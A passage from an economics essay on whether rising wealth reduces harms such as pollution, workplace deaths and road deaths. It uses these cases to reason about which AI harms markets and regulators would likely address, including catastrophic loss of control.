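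World emissions nevertheless grew by 0.8 percent a year over the same decade, down from about 3 percent a year in the 2000s. The Global Carbon Project wrote in *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* that progress in many countries had not offset the growth in global energy demand. Emissions from China, the largest emitter with 32 percent of the total, were nearly flat in 2025, with a projected rise of 0.4 percent according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), a summary from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. India's emissions were growing by 1.4 percent.

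The newest figures show a small fall in fossil emissions, but it is too early to call this the world's turning point. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, down 0.4 percent on the year before. Some of the fall comes from solar and wind power, and some from a drop in oil use that is probably a temporary reaction to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran. Once deforestation and other changes in land use are included, total emissions are still expected to rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

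The harm from carbon dioxide would keep growing even after a real peak in emissions because the gas, unlike smoke, accumulates. A country that has cut its emissions by 14 percent still adds to the problem every year, but more slowly. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, project that by 2029 the world will have emitted as much as it can while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

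In the same paper, Deng and colleagues report that emissions from power generation fell by 0.9 percent in 2025 while total world emissions rose, and they credit clean electricity with avoiding 10.3 billion tonnes. When a clean substitute gets cheap enough, people will adopt it even if they don't care much about the harm from pollution. Similarly, a fall in the cost of making AI safe might do more good than an increase in what people are willing to pay for it.

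### What the falling pollutants have in common

The table below compares six kinds of environmental damage. The ratings are rough and several are debatable, but the differences between the top and bottom rows are large.

| Harm | Who suffers | Visibility | Delay | Reversible? | Cost of cutting it | As incomes rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty water, missing sewers | Household and neighborhood | High | Days | Mostly | Moderate | Fell from the start |
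| City smoke and soot | City | High | Hours to years | Air clears in days | Low to moderate | Fell from middle incomes |
| Sulfur dioxide | City, region and neighboring countries | Medium | Days for lungs, years for lakes | Mostly, but slowly | Moderate | Fell in most rich countries; no clear turn worldwide |
| Municipal waste | Neighborhood, then people near the dump | High until collected | Short | Partly | High | Kept rising |
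| Deforestation | Local people and the world | High | Years | Partly; extinct species are gone | High where people need land | No clear relation |
| Carbon dioxide | The world | Very low | Decades | Not for centuries | High, but falling for electricity | Falls in many rich countries; world total near its record |

The pollution that fell most reliably was local, quick to cause harm and affordable to fix. The people it harmed were largely the ones who would pay for the fix, and they could tell whether it had worked.

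Sulfur and carbon dioxide make the most useful comparison, because both come largely from burning fossil fuels. Liddle and Messinis also applied their method to carbon in a similar group of rich countries, and found an upside-down U in only four of 23, compared with 19 of 25 for sulfur. Differences in wealth can hardly explain that gap. Their explanation is that sulfur harms health and the environment nearby, while the harm from carbon is worldwide, in the future and uncertain in extent. Removing sulfur from fuel or smoke is also much easier than doing without the fuel.

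Waste suggests that visibility alone doesn't explain which pollutants fell. Everyone can see garbage in the street, and richer cities pay to have it collected. But after collection, households no longer suffer from what they threw away, so they have little reason to throw away less. Six examples are also too few to show which feature matters most, because global harms tend to be delayed and hard to see as well.

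A late fall in pollution does more good when the harm is reversible, so it helps far more with smoke than with carbon dioxide. Reversibility does little to make pollution fall.

### Where AI harms fit

Some AI harms resemble city smoke. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a driverless car keeps hitting cyclists, the harm shows up quickly and the victims are identifiable. The company can repair or withdraw the product, and the victims can complain to a government with power over the company. The pollution record gives fairly good reason to expect richer societies to reduce this kind of harm. AI-assisted cyberattacks are closer to sulfur dioxide, since the damage is soon obvious but the source is often in another country.

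Of these pollutants, carbon dioxide is the closest parallel to loss of control over advanced AI, the irreversible transfer of power that Growiec and Prettner fear. Loss of control could hurt people everywhere, perhaps with little visible warning, and nobody knows what preventing it would cost. It could also be considerably worse, because people who had permanently lost control of AI could not limit the damage afterward. Countries that were slow to act on climate change still can, since the damage builds gradually and scientists have been able to measure the warming for decades.

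Loss of control may be easier to deal with than carbon emissions in one respect. Cutting carbon means changing power stations, factories and more than a billion vehicles, and each country gets only a small part of the benefit from its own cuts. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a country that hosts one would protect its own population by preventing a catastrophe, so it has a stronger reason to act alone. But its public would have to accept the burden of prevention before the damage was visible. Of the six harms in the table, carbon dioxide is the one that countries have tried to cut mainly because of future damage, and OECD emissions did not peak until decades after scientists began warning about them.

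## Whether wealth or slower growth bends the pollution curve

By the time a country's air gets cleaner, the country is usually richer and growing more slowly than it was while industrializing. If wealth cleans the air, faster growth should bring clean air sooner, but if the slowdown does, faster growth should delay it. Economists have modeled both explanations, and either model can produce the upside-down U.

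### Demand that begins at a threshold

Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, attributes the curve to demand for cleaner production. In her model, a society chooses among production methods, and the dirtier ones yield more goods. Levinson (2000), in *The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, points out that a poor society uses the dirtiest method available and would use an even dirtier one if it could, so its pollution rises in step with its output. Above a certain income, people prefer cleaner methods even though they yield less, and pollution immediately starts to fall.

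A simplified version, with numbers chosen for convenience, shows what this requires. Let A be the most that society could produce with the dirtiest method, and let z, between 0 and 1, be the dirtiness of the method it chooses. It makes C = Az goods and emits P = Az² of pollution, so a method that halves output cuts pollution to a quarter. Society picks the z that maximizes u(C) − P/2, where u is the utility function used earlier for the value of life. Until A reaches 1, the best choice is the dirtiest method. After that, the best z is A^(−γ/(1+γ)), which makes pollution

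P = A^((1−γ)/(1+γ)).

The outcome now depends on γ, the curvature of utility. The table shows a society that could produce eight times as much as it did at the threshold, where output and pollution were both 1.

| γ | Goods produced | Pollution | Share of possible output given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 65 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 75 percent |

Pollution falls only if γ is above 1. Wage studies in rich countries mostly failed to support a wealth effect that strong. If γ is lower, pollution keeps rising, but more slowly than output.

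Better technology can make up for weak demand. Stern cites a general rule from Roberto Pasten and Eugenio Figueroa for models of this kind. Growth reduces pollution if γ is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use other inputs instead of polluting. In the example, that elasticity is 1, so γ must be above 1. If the elasticity were 2, γ would only need to be above 0.5.

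### The Green Solow model

*The Green Solow model* (Brock and Taylor, 2010) produces the same curve without any change in what people want. It adds pollution to Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth, in which a country grows fast while it is short of machines and buildings, and more slowly as it acquires them.

Their society always spends the same share of its output on abatement, which means preventing or removing pollution. Its emissions are

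E = Ω × a × F,

where F is output before abatement, Ω is the pollution that each unit of output creates, and a is the fraction that escapes after abatement. Because the share spent on abatement never changes, neither does a. But abatement technology improves, which Brock and Taylor represent as a steady fall in Ω at a rate g_A. Emissions therefore grow at the growth rate of output minus g_A.

Output in turn depends on capital K, the number of workers L and the productivity of each worker B:

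F = K^φ (BL)^(1−φ).

Here φ is capital's share of income, about a third. Let n be the growth rate of the workforce, g_B the growth rate of productivity, and k the amount of capital per unit of effective labor, K/BL. Then

growth of output = n + g_B + φ × (growth of k),

growth of k = s × k^(φ−1) − (n + g_B + d),

where s is the share of output invested and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Since φ is less than 1, each addition to k makes the first term of the second equation smaller. Capital per unit of effective labor grows quickly at first, then slowly, and finally not at all, and output growth settles at n + g_B.

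If g_A is greater than n + g_B, emissions rise while output grows faster than g_A, peak when output growth slows to g_A, and then fall. Otherwise, they never peak.

Suppose the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, productivity by 2 percent and abatement technology by 4 percent, while capital wears out at 5 percent a year. In a country with little capital, output might grow by 7 percent a year at first, so emissions rise by 3 percent a year. After about 15 years, output growth has slowed to 4 percent and emissions peak. In the long run, output grows by 3 percent a year and emissions fall by 1 percent. Now suppose that AI permanently raises productivity growth from 2 to 9 percent, while abatement technology still improves by 4 percent a year. Output growth settles at 10 percent, and emissions rise by 6 percent a year forever.

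Income has no influence of its own in this model. If one country's workers start out twice as productive as another's, with twice as much capital each, its emissions peak in the same year but at twice the income. Brock and Taylor think this is why researchers have had such trouble finding a common turning point.

A policy of spending a larger share of output on abatement lowers emissions and brings their peak forward, but it can't turn a long-run rise in emissions into a fall. Faster progress in abatement technology can. Brock and Taylor think strict rules probably encourage such progress. If so, public demand for strict rules could still explain why the pollution curve bends.

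### What the records show

Brock and Taylor found that American emissions per dollar of output were already falling in 1948, when their data begin, for all six air pollutants they examined. Total emissions of sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (vapors from fuels and solvents) did not peak until about 25 years later. Nitrogen oxides took almost 50 years to peak, and carbon dioxide had still not peaked when the sample ended in 1998. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that people ignore pollution until they reach some income. In that case, emissions per dollar should stay flat until that point and then drop sharply, taking total emissions down with them.

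A threshold model also fits the costs badly. In the table above, the society whose pollution halved gave up three quarters of its possible output, and that share keeps rising as it gets richer. Americans cut sulfur dioxide emissions from about 32 million tons in 1973 to 17 million in 2001, yet for two decades their spending to control the main air pollutants stayed at about half a percent of GDP. In 15 European countries, sulfur emissions per dollar fell by almost 10 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, while pollution control of all kinds cost an average of 1.3 percent of national income. Better pollution-control technology is the obvious explanation for such large cuts at so little cost.

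This evidence counts against a sudden rise in demand, but not against demand having an effect. New York, Pittsburgh, St. Louis and Los Angeles were regulating pollution well before the national laws of the 1970s, so local pressure may have caused some of the early fall in emissions per dollar. Stern also notes that developing countries have adopted environmental policies before becoming rich.

The Green Solow model also has trouble fitting the data. Brock and Taylor tested it on carbon dioxide emissions in 173 countries from 1960 to 1998, when hardly anyone was trying to cut them. As the model predicts, emissions per person generally grew faster in countries where they started low. But the estimates imply that capital receives about 70% of income, which Brock and Taylor acknowledge is too high. The model also requires poor countries to grow faster than rich ones, and Stern notes that they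 have not reliably done so.

A more damaging objection is that emissions per dollar rise before they fall, as Stefanski (2010) found in *On the Mechanics of the "Green Solow Model"*. Growth in emissions has therefore slowed because of both slower GDP growth and the change in emissions per dollar, and he calculated that the second effect is up to ten times as large. By assuming that emissions per dollar always fall at the same rate, Brock and Taylor left out the main cause of the curve. Their American data could hardly have revealed the problem, because by 1948 the United States was long past its early industrialization.

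Slower growth is thus part of the explanation, but probably a small part. Something else made each dollar of output cleaner, and neither model does much to explain what.

### Scale, composition and technique

To find out, economists divide changes in pollution into three effects. The scale effect comes from producing more of everything. The composition effect comes from producing a different mix of goods, such as less steel and more software. The technique effect comes from making the same goods with less pollution. If a_i is industry i's emissions per dollar and s_i its share of national output Y, total emissions are

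E = Y × (a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + ... + a_n s_n).

Growth in Y is the scale effect, changes in the shares are the composition effect, and changes in the a's are the technique effect.

A cleaner mix of industries can hold pollution down only temporarily, as Brock and Taylor showed in an earlier review also called *Economic Growth and the Environment*. Suppose a country moves all its production into industries that emit a tenth as much per dollar. At 2 percent growth, output takes 116 years to grow tenfold and cancel the gain. At 10 percent it takes 24 years, and at 30 percent less than nine. After that, the country has no cleaner industry to move to, and only better techniques can help.

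Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, measured the three effects in American factories. Between 1990 and 2008, the factories' emissions of the most common air pollutants fell by 60 percent even though they produced much more. Shapiro and Walker matched pollution records with census data on 1,440 products and calculated what would have happened if making each product had stayed as dirty as it was in 1990. Emissions of nitrogen oxides would have risen by 20 to 30 percent, but they fell by almost half. The mix of products had barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from technique. Little of it came from dirty work moving to China and Mexico, which is a popular explanation.

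### Why the factories got cleaner

Cleaner techniques could have come from regulation or from more efficient factories that burn less fuel for each product. To separate these causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms spend money on abatement to avoid a tax on pollution. The United States had no such general tax, so the tax in the model stands for hundreds of overlapping rules. Shapiro and Walker set it at the level that would have made firms behave as they did. By this measure, regulation became more than twice as strict between 1990 and 2008.

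They then let one cause at a time follow its historical path while holding the others at their 1990 levels. With only foreign competition changing, emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2008 would have been about 5 percent lower than in 1990. Changes in American competitiveness, which include productivity growth, would have left emissions almost unchanged. Shifts in what consumers bought would have raised them by roughly 20 percent. Regulation alone accounted for most of the actual fall. The 2015 version of the paper put regulation's share at "75 percent or more", but the later version uses only the word "most".

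The productivity result is the most relevant to AI because the hoped-for AI boom is a boom in productivity. More productive factories emit less per unit of output, but other producers can use the workers, machines and fuel they save, and those producers pollute too. On this evidence, an AI that made factories more efficient would not reduce their total pollution unless it helped clean factories much more than dirty ones.

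The estimate for regulation has a weakness. Shapiro and Walker infer a stricter tax mainly from lower emissions per unit of output, so they could mistake the effect of cheaper scrubbers, the devices that remove pollutants from smoke, for stricter regulation.

They first checked the inferred tax against a program that began in the eastern United States in 2003, which capped nitrogen oxide emissions and let firms trade permits. The tax rose sharply in the industries and states the program covered, with no sign of a rise beforehand. They also applied the method to carbon dioxide, which was almost unregulated, and found that its inferred tax fell by about 4 percent. Since the same fuels produce carbon dioxide and the regulated pollutants, a general improvement in efficiency should have reduced both. This result does not rule out cheaper scrubbers, which do not reduce carbon dioxide, but it makes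 regulation the most likely main cause.

Rising incomes alone evidently don't produce pollution limits, since the same Americans got much stricter limits on soot and sulfur dioxide but almost none on carbon dioxide.

### Growth against the time effect

Stern's worldwide estimates make it possible to calculate how much growth an improving technology can absorb. With middle values for the effect of income on industrial emissions, and for the time effect (the yearly change apart from income growth) where he found a clear one,

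growth of emissions per person = 0.87 × (growth of income per person) − 1.25 percent.

Emissions hold steady when income grows by 1.25/0.87, or about 1.4 percent a year. They fall if growth is slower and rise if it is faster. At 10 percent growth, they rise by about 7.5 percent a year and double in less than ten years.

The middle values combine pollutants that behave differently, so the table also applies Stern's separate estimates. For carbon dioxide, it uses his measured time effect of −0.25 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

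| Emissions per person | Income growth at which they hold steady | At 2 percent growth | At 10 percent growth | At 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 1.4 percent | +0.5 percent a year | +7.5 percent | +25 percent |
| Sulfur dioxide | 1.2 percent | +0.7 percent | +7.6 percent | +25 percent |
| Greenhouse gases from energy and industry | 1.1 percent | +0.7 percent | +7.6 percent | +25 percent |
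| Greenhouse gases from farming and land use | 3.4 percent | −0.6 percent | +3.0 percent | +12 percent |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.3 percent | +1.5 percent | +8.7 percent | +26 percent |

These figures describe a country with an average income. In richer countries, growth adds less sulfur dioxide. Stern's estimates imply that in a country four times as rich, a 1 percent rise in income adds only about 0.5 percent to sulfur emissions, so the country can grow by a little over 2 percent a year before they rise. Rich countries typically grow at about that rate, which helps explain why so many of them cut their sulfur emissions. They were richer than the countries where emissions were still climbing, and they were also growing more slowly. At 10 percent growth, even the richer country's sulfur emissions would rise by nearly 4 percent a year.

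The calculation extrapolates beyond Stern's data. None of the countries he studied averaged 10 percent growth over several decades, let alone 30 percent, and the relationship might change at such rates. The figures are also per person, so total emissions would rise faster than these figures if the population grew.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the time effect would stay the same if growth sped up. It might not, because a fast-growing economy replaces old equipment sooner and can afford more research, and AI might speed up AI safety research. But to hold emissions steady at 10 percent growth, the time effect would have to be about seven times the middle value.

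*Energy in Economic Growth*, a study of 180 countries between 1950 and 2014, found no tendency for energy use per dollar of output to fall faster when labor productivity sped up, and concluded that "Faster growth is not greener." Shanker and Stern (2018) studied 100 countries from 1970 to 2010 and concluded that energy use per dollar never falls faster than output grows, as long as energy gets no more expensive to extract. However, energy use is an imperfect guide to pollution, because a scrubber can clean a power station's smoke without reducing the fuel it burns.

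Europe's sulfur record is more hopeful. The 15 countries cut emissions per dollar by an average of almost 10 percent a year, which would be about enough to cancel 10 percent growth. But their incomes were growing far more slowly than that, and they could measure sulfur and already knew how to remove it. Even the fastest of them, the Czech Republic, cut emissions per dollar by less than 19 percent a year, so its emissions would still have risen at 30 percent growth.

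## Deaths at work and on the roads

If rising wealth leads to safety anywhere, it should do so at work, because workers can ask their employer for more money to do a dangerous job or leave for a safer one. By contrast, people who breathe a factory's smoke usually have no dealings with its owner.

American jobs have become much safer. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* reports that about 23,000 workers died in industrial accidents in 1913, or 61 in every 100,000. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that counted deaths differently, put the rate at 37 in 1933 and 4 in 1997. The latest official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), is 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers.

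Some of the decline, but probably not most of it, came from people leaving mines and farms for shops and offices. Among miners alone, the death rate fell 13-fold, from 329 per 100,000 in 1911–1915 to 25 in 1996–1997, nearly as large a drop as for all workers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank allied with labor unions, reports that the rate in construction fell from 25 to about 11 between the 1980s and 2009.

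### The price of a dangerous job

Economists call the extra pay for dangerous jobs a compensating wage differential. According to an article by the economist Kip Viscusi for Econlib, an online economics library, an American blue-collar worker who faces a 1-in-25,000 chance each year of dying on the job typically earns about $280 a year more because of it, which implies a value of a statistical life of $7 million.

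The extra pay gives employers a reason to buy safety. Suppose a factory has 1,000 such workers and so pays $280,000 a year in extra wages for the danger. Guards on its machines would halve the risk and save the owner $140,000 of that. If the guards cost $200,000 a year, the owner won't install them. Now suppose everyone's income doubles and the cost of the guards stays the same. Viscusi estimates that a 10 percent rise in income raises the extra pay workers require for risk by 6 percent. The guards would then save about $212,000 a year, so the owner would install them even if no law required it.

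Viscusi credits growing wealth with the long decline in workplace deaths. Between 1933 and 1970, before Congress created a national workplace safety agency, disposable income per person tripled and the death rate halved, from 37 to 18 per 100,000. But at his own elasticity of 0.6, tripling income only roughly doubles the price of risk. For wealth alone to explain the record, employers would have had to halve deaths in response to that doubling. Employers also faced pressure from outside the market, because by 1933 nearly every state had a law that made them pay for accidents.

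The size of the wage premium is uncertain too. Lavetti (2023) reviewed decades of estimates in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* and found "persistent credibility challenges". The Economic Policy Institute objects that the theory assumes workers know the risks and can easily find other jobs. Nursing assistants get hurt at more than twice the average rate, yet their median pay barely exceeds the poverty line for a family of four. Studies tend to find larger premiums for white, unionized and better-paid workers, which suggests that the premium depends on bargaining power as well as danger.

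Viscusi accepts that workers' information is imperfect, but argues that they generally know which industries are dangerous, and that more than a third of those who quit manufacturing jobs do so after finding the hazards worse than they expected. This is good evidence that workers respond to dangers they can see, but weaker evidence that their pay makes up for those dangers.

### High wages and cheap accidents

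The experience of the United States around 1900 suggests that high wages alone don't make work safe. Historian Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* describes an economy with high pay and exceptionally dangerous work. Between 1900 and 1904, about 3.5 of every 1,000 American soft-coal miners died each year, compared with 1.3 in Britain. The American rate had risen by 40 percent in a decade, while the British rate had fallen. American train crews died at more than three times the British rate.

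High wages contributed to deaths at work because they encouraged employers to save labor even when the faster method was more dangerous. American mines relied heavily on blasting, and miners worked in scattered rooms where they were hard to supervise. Accidents also cost employers little. Courts usually denied damages if the worker had accepted the danger or been partly at fault, or if a fellow worker was to blame. About half the families of workers who died on the job got nothing, and on average a family received about half a year's pay.

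Workers' compensation laws raised that cost by making employers pay for injuries at work no matter who was at fault. More than forty states adopted them between 1911 and 1921. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculated that under these laws a death cost between two and eight years of the worker's earnings in most states. Aldrich traces the long decline in accidents to these laws and a similar federal law for railroads. Companies put guards on machines, set up safety departments and made workers wear hard hats. In the steel industry, the death rate fell by two-thirds between 1910–1913 and 1937–1939.

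The same laws seem to have made coal mining deadlier. Fishback and Kantor report that having a compensation law was associated with a 28 percent higher death rate in coal mines, after accounting for other regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes. A second estimate is 19 percent. Better reporting of deaths may explain some of the increase, but the laws also plausibly made miners less careful. Miners were paid by the ton, so stopping to prop up the roof lost them money, and they had less reason to stop once they could count on compensation for an injury. Owners could have prevented these accidents only by hiring many more supervisors to walk to distant parts of the mine, and paying the claims was cheaper.

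In factories, by contrast, a foreman could watch dozens of people at once, and a guard over a blade protected careless workers as well as careful ones. Deaths from machinery declined under workers' compensation, although a reanalysis found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Viscusi cites estimates that deaths in modern workplaces would rise by 27 percent if workers' compensation were removed and not replaced. Making someone pay for a harm evidently works best when that person can prevent it cheaply.

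Workers paid for much of their own protection through lower wages. In coal mining, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, roughly what the insurance cost the employer. In the unionized building trades, pay hardly changed. Unions therefore affected who paid for safety, but most statistical studies have not found that they clearly affected accidents. Fishback found that large coal companies used their political power to limit the scope of mine safety laws and to press for rules that inspectors would enforce more against miners than against owners.

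Rapid growth also made work more dangerous for a time. In Aldrich's figures, manufacturing injuries rose from 14.9 to 18.6 per million hours worked between 1939 and 1945, and from 12.0 to 15.2 between 1960 and 1970. In a boom, factories ran at full capacity and took on new workers, who were more likely to get hurt. An economy can therefore become safer over several decades as it gets richer, but more dangerous in the years when it grows fastest.

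### What inspectors add

The rise in injuries during the 1960s helped persuade Congress to create the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. The workplace death rate fell by about 2 percent a year between 1933 and 1970. Death certificates show a faster fall of 3.7 percent a year between 1980 and 1995. OSHA may have contributed to the faster fall, but so may seat belts and better emergency medicine.

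The Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* describes several early studies that found little or no effect from OSHA, though others had different results. Viscusi puts the reduction in injuries at 4 percent at most, and he attributes this to OSHA's fines being small compared with the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work. The fines came to $149 million in 2002, while he estimates the extra wages at about $245 billion a year.

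Better evidence came from inspections that regulators had assigned by lottery. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that injury rates at inspected employers in California fell by 9.4 percent (confidence interval about 2 to 18 percent) and injury costs fell by 26 percent.

The same researchers then studied 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in OSHA's national program. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports a 4 percent reduction in serious injuries at the workplaces OSHA inspected, just short of statistical significance. About a quarter of the comparison group also got an inspection within the next three years, which would hide part of the effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023),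 in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. On the later estimate, that works out to roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements. A rich public that wanted safer work would presumably pay for more inspections at that price. But OSHA carried out 20 percent fewer inspections over six months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, according to figures from Senator Elizabeth Warren that Mehta reported in a trade magazine.

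The lotteries measure the effect of one visit, not the effect of having safety rules at all. Coal again provides the clearest evidence of that broader effect. In 1969, Congress imposed mandatory safety standards on every coal mine and gave federal inspectors much more power. The death rate in 1971–1975 was about half what it had been in 1966–1970. Miners' incomes can't have risen nearly enough in five years to explain that. Unlike compensation laws, the 1969 law didn't leave it to mine owners to decide whether preventing a death was worth the money.

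The death rate for American workers as a whole kept falling for decades afterward, but it has barely changed since the mid-2010s, while Americans have become considerably richer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) shows a rate of 3.4 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2015, a peak of 3.7 in 2022 and 3.3 in 2024. The National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends*, which leaves out homicides and suicides, shows the same rate in 2024 as in 2013.

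Differences between rich countries are just as hard to explain by income. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the US workplace death rate is six times Great Britain's, though Britain is not richer. Industry mix doesn't account for America's poor record, since its death rate in manufacturing alone is 50 percent higher than the European Union's.

### More cars, fewer deaths per car

Road deaths have followed the upside-down U more closely than most pollutants. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, studied 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They split the death rate into two parts:

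deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle.

As a poor country grows, people buy cars and motorcycles faster than driving gets safer, so more of them die on the roads. Later, most households that want a car have one, while deaths per vehicle keep falling. The table shows the effect of a 1 percent rise in income, as estimated by Kopits and Cropper's preferred equations. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

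| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Vehicles per person | Deaths per vehicle | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | +1.57 percent | −0.87 percent | +0.70 percent |
| $6,000 | +1.19 percent | −1.04 percent | +0.15 percent |
| $8,000 | +0.82 percent | −0.88 percent | −0.06 percent |
| $10,000 | +0.19 percent | −1.14 percent | −0.95 percent |

When Kopits and Cropper estimated deaths per person directly, the turning point came at an income of about $8,600. *Traffic Death Around the World*, an article about the study in *Resources* magazine, notes that most European countries had reached that income by the early 1970s. When they assumed the same time effect in every country, the turning point dropped to about $6,100.

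That assumption was wrong. At any given income, the road death rate fell by about 1.5 percent a year in rich countries but rose by about 2.3 percent a year in India. Something other than income was making Indian roads more dangerous. Kopits and Cropper projected that if these trends continued, road deaths would fall by 28 percent in rich countries and rise by 144 percent in South Asia between 2000 and 2020.

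Only some of the improvement in rich countries came from people paying for their own safety. Many people who would once have walked beside traffic were now in cars, where they were more likely to survive a crash. Resources' *Declining Traffic Fatalities* also credits less alcohol abuse, better medical services and a smaller share of young drivers. The last has little to do with demand for safety.

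If the curve stayed the same, faster growth would shorten the period in which deaths rise with income. A country growing by 2 percent a year takes 39 years to get from $4,000 to $8,600, while one growing by 10 percent takes eight. But the faster-growing country would have only those eight years to build safer roads and hospitals and to get drunk drivers off the road.

Recent American data show that the decline in road deaths can level off as income rises. At incomes far above the turning point, the estimates imply that deaths per person should fall about as fast as income rises. According to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, there were 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014. The rate then rose, and 42,721 people died in 2022. By 2025, after 11 years of economic growth, the rate was back down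 to 1.10, with 36,640 deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) describes this as the second-lowest rate since records began in 1975.

NHTSA estimates that traffic deaths fell in the first quarter of 2026, the sixteenth quarterly decline in a row. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports a 3.4 percent drop in the death rate per mile from 2025.

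### Which AI harms would carry a price

Accidents at work and on the roads happen often enough to count, so insurers can charge dangerous employers more and inspectors can find the worst factories. Workers can also bargain or leave. Pedestrians can't bargain with drivers, but the police can count deaths and courts can make drivers pay.

Occupational disease lacks several of these features, and the response to it has been much weaker. The Economic Policy Institute cites an estimate that 26,000 to 72,000 Americans die each year from diseases they got at work, at least five times as many as die from workplace injuries. The workers at risk are the same, with the same incomes and employers, but a cancer may appear decades after the exposure, when it is hard to say which job caused it. Viscusi argues that asbestos lawsuits came so long after the exposure that companies could not have anticipated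 them, so the threat of being sued did not make them more careful.

Many AI harms resemble accidents. If an AI system keeps losing a company's orders, the company will notice and can switch to another supplier. If a warehouse robot injures people, workers can demand more pay and insurers can raise the owner's premiums. Rising incomes should increase this pressure. But as in the coal mines, it matters who pays. If only the AI's developer can fix a fault, charging the warehouse for each injury will help only if the warehouse can put pressure on the developer.

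The market would put almost no price on a catastrophe that fell on everyone. Suppose an AI company with 5,000 employees creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 340 million Americans. At $10 million per statistical life, that risk costs the public $340 billion a year. If the employees charged for their own share of the danger, the company would pay them $5 million, but they have no reason to charge even that. A miner who quits escapes the risk of a roof collapse, while an AI researcher who quits is in as much danger as before. Customers who switch to another company gain no protection either. If growing wealth doubled what everyone would pay to avoid the catastrophe, the cost to the public would rise to $680 billion a year, and the company would still pay nothing for the risk.

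Liability wouldn't fill the gap, since no company could pay for damage on that scale and there might be nobody left to sue it. The remaining hope is that smaller disasters would frighten people into acting first, as they did in mining. In 1907, explosions killed 911 American coal miners, at least 362 of them at Monongah, West Virginia. Congress responded by creating the Bureau of Mines, which helped develop ways to prevent explosions, and annual deaths from them fell from an average of 477 in 1906–1910 to fewer than three in the early 1990s. Mine operators still seem to react to disasters nearby. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) found that productivity at mines near a disaster was 11 percent lower in the second year afterward, which may mean that operators gave up some output for safety. But the mining industry had many explosions to learn from, and after each one most of the country's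 miners, engineers and lawmakers were still alive to work on preventing the next.

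## How demand becomes regulation and how long it takes

Congress created the Bureau of Mines three years after the mine explosions of 1907, but the bureau's inspectors had no right to enter a mine until 1941. Explosions are among the easiest harms to notice, yet public alarm about them took decades to produce enforceable rules.

A country normally goes through five steps to protect people from a harm. Someone notices that people are getting sick or dying, researchers trace the damage to a cause, those who want it stopped organize, legislators pass a law, and officials enforce it. Each step usually depends on the one before, so the delays add up. If researchers need 40 years to trace a harm, passing a law quickly shortens the total delay only slightly.

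Organizing is difficult because a rule often costs a few people a lot and benefits many people a little. Suppose a rule would cost one company $100 million and would be worth $2 to each of 100 million people. The benefits are twice the cost, but the company has a strong reason to fight the rule, and hardly anyone will give up an evening for $2. If growth doubles what people would pay for protection, each person still has only $4 at stake.

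### Stricter rules in richer countries

Despite these obstacles, richer countries do regulate more. *Environmental Regulation and Development* (Dasgupta, Mody and colleagues, 2001) scored the environmental policies of 31 countries, using reports that governments had prepared for the 1992 Earth Summit. The scores rose steeply with income. Countries tended to protect natural resources first, then regulate water pollution and finally air pollution. Because the governments were describing their own policies, the scores may reflect the rules on paper better than how they were enforced.

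*Confronting the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues, 2002), by a second World Bank team, gives three reasons for the pattern. Countries make pollution a higher priority once they have paid for basic health and education. They can also afford more inspectors and technicians. Richer, better-educated communities can press for cleaner factories whatever the national government does.

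Communities do not need money to apply that last kind of pressure. In Asia and Latin America, poor communities have often penalized dangerous polluters where official regulation was weak or missing, sometimes with the help of religious institutions.

Wealth may do more to speed up a response than to start one. Countries with quite different incomes began cutting sulfur emissions at about the same time. One explanation is that public support for environmental protection rose sharply in many of them around 1970, and the richer ones then cleaned up faster.

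### Whose demands count

Grossman and Krueger suspected that the pollution curve came mainly from citizens demanding stricter rules, and warned that nothing about the process was automatic. Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, asked which citizens get what they demand. In their model, a government chooses the amount of pollution that maximizes

p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + ... + pₙbₙ,

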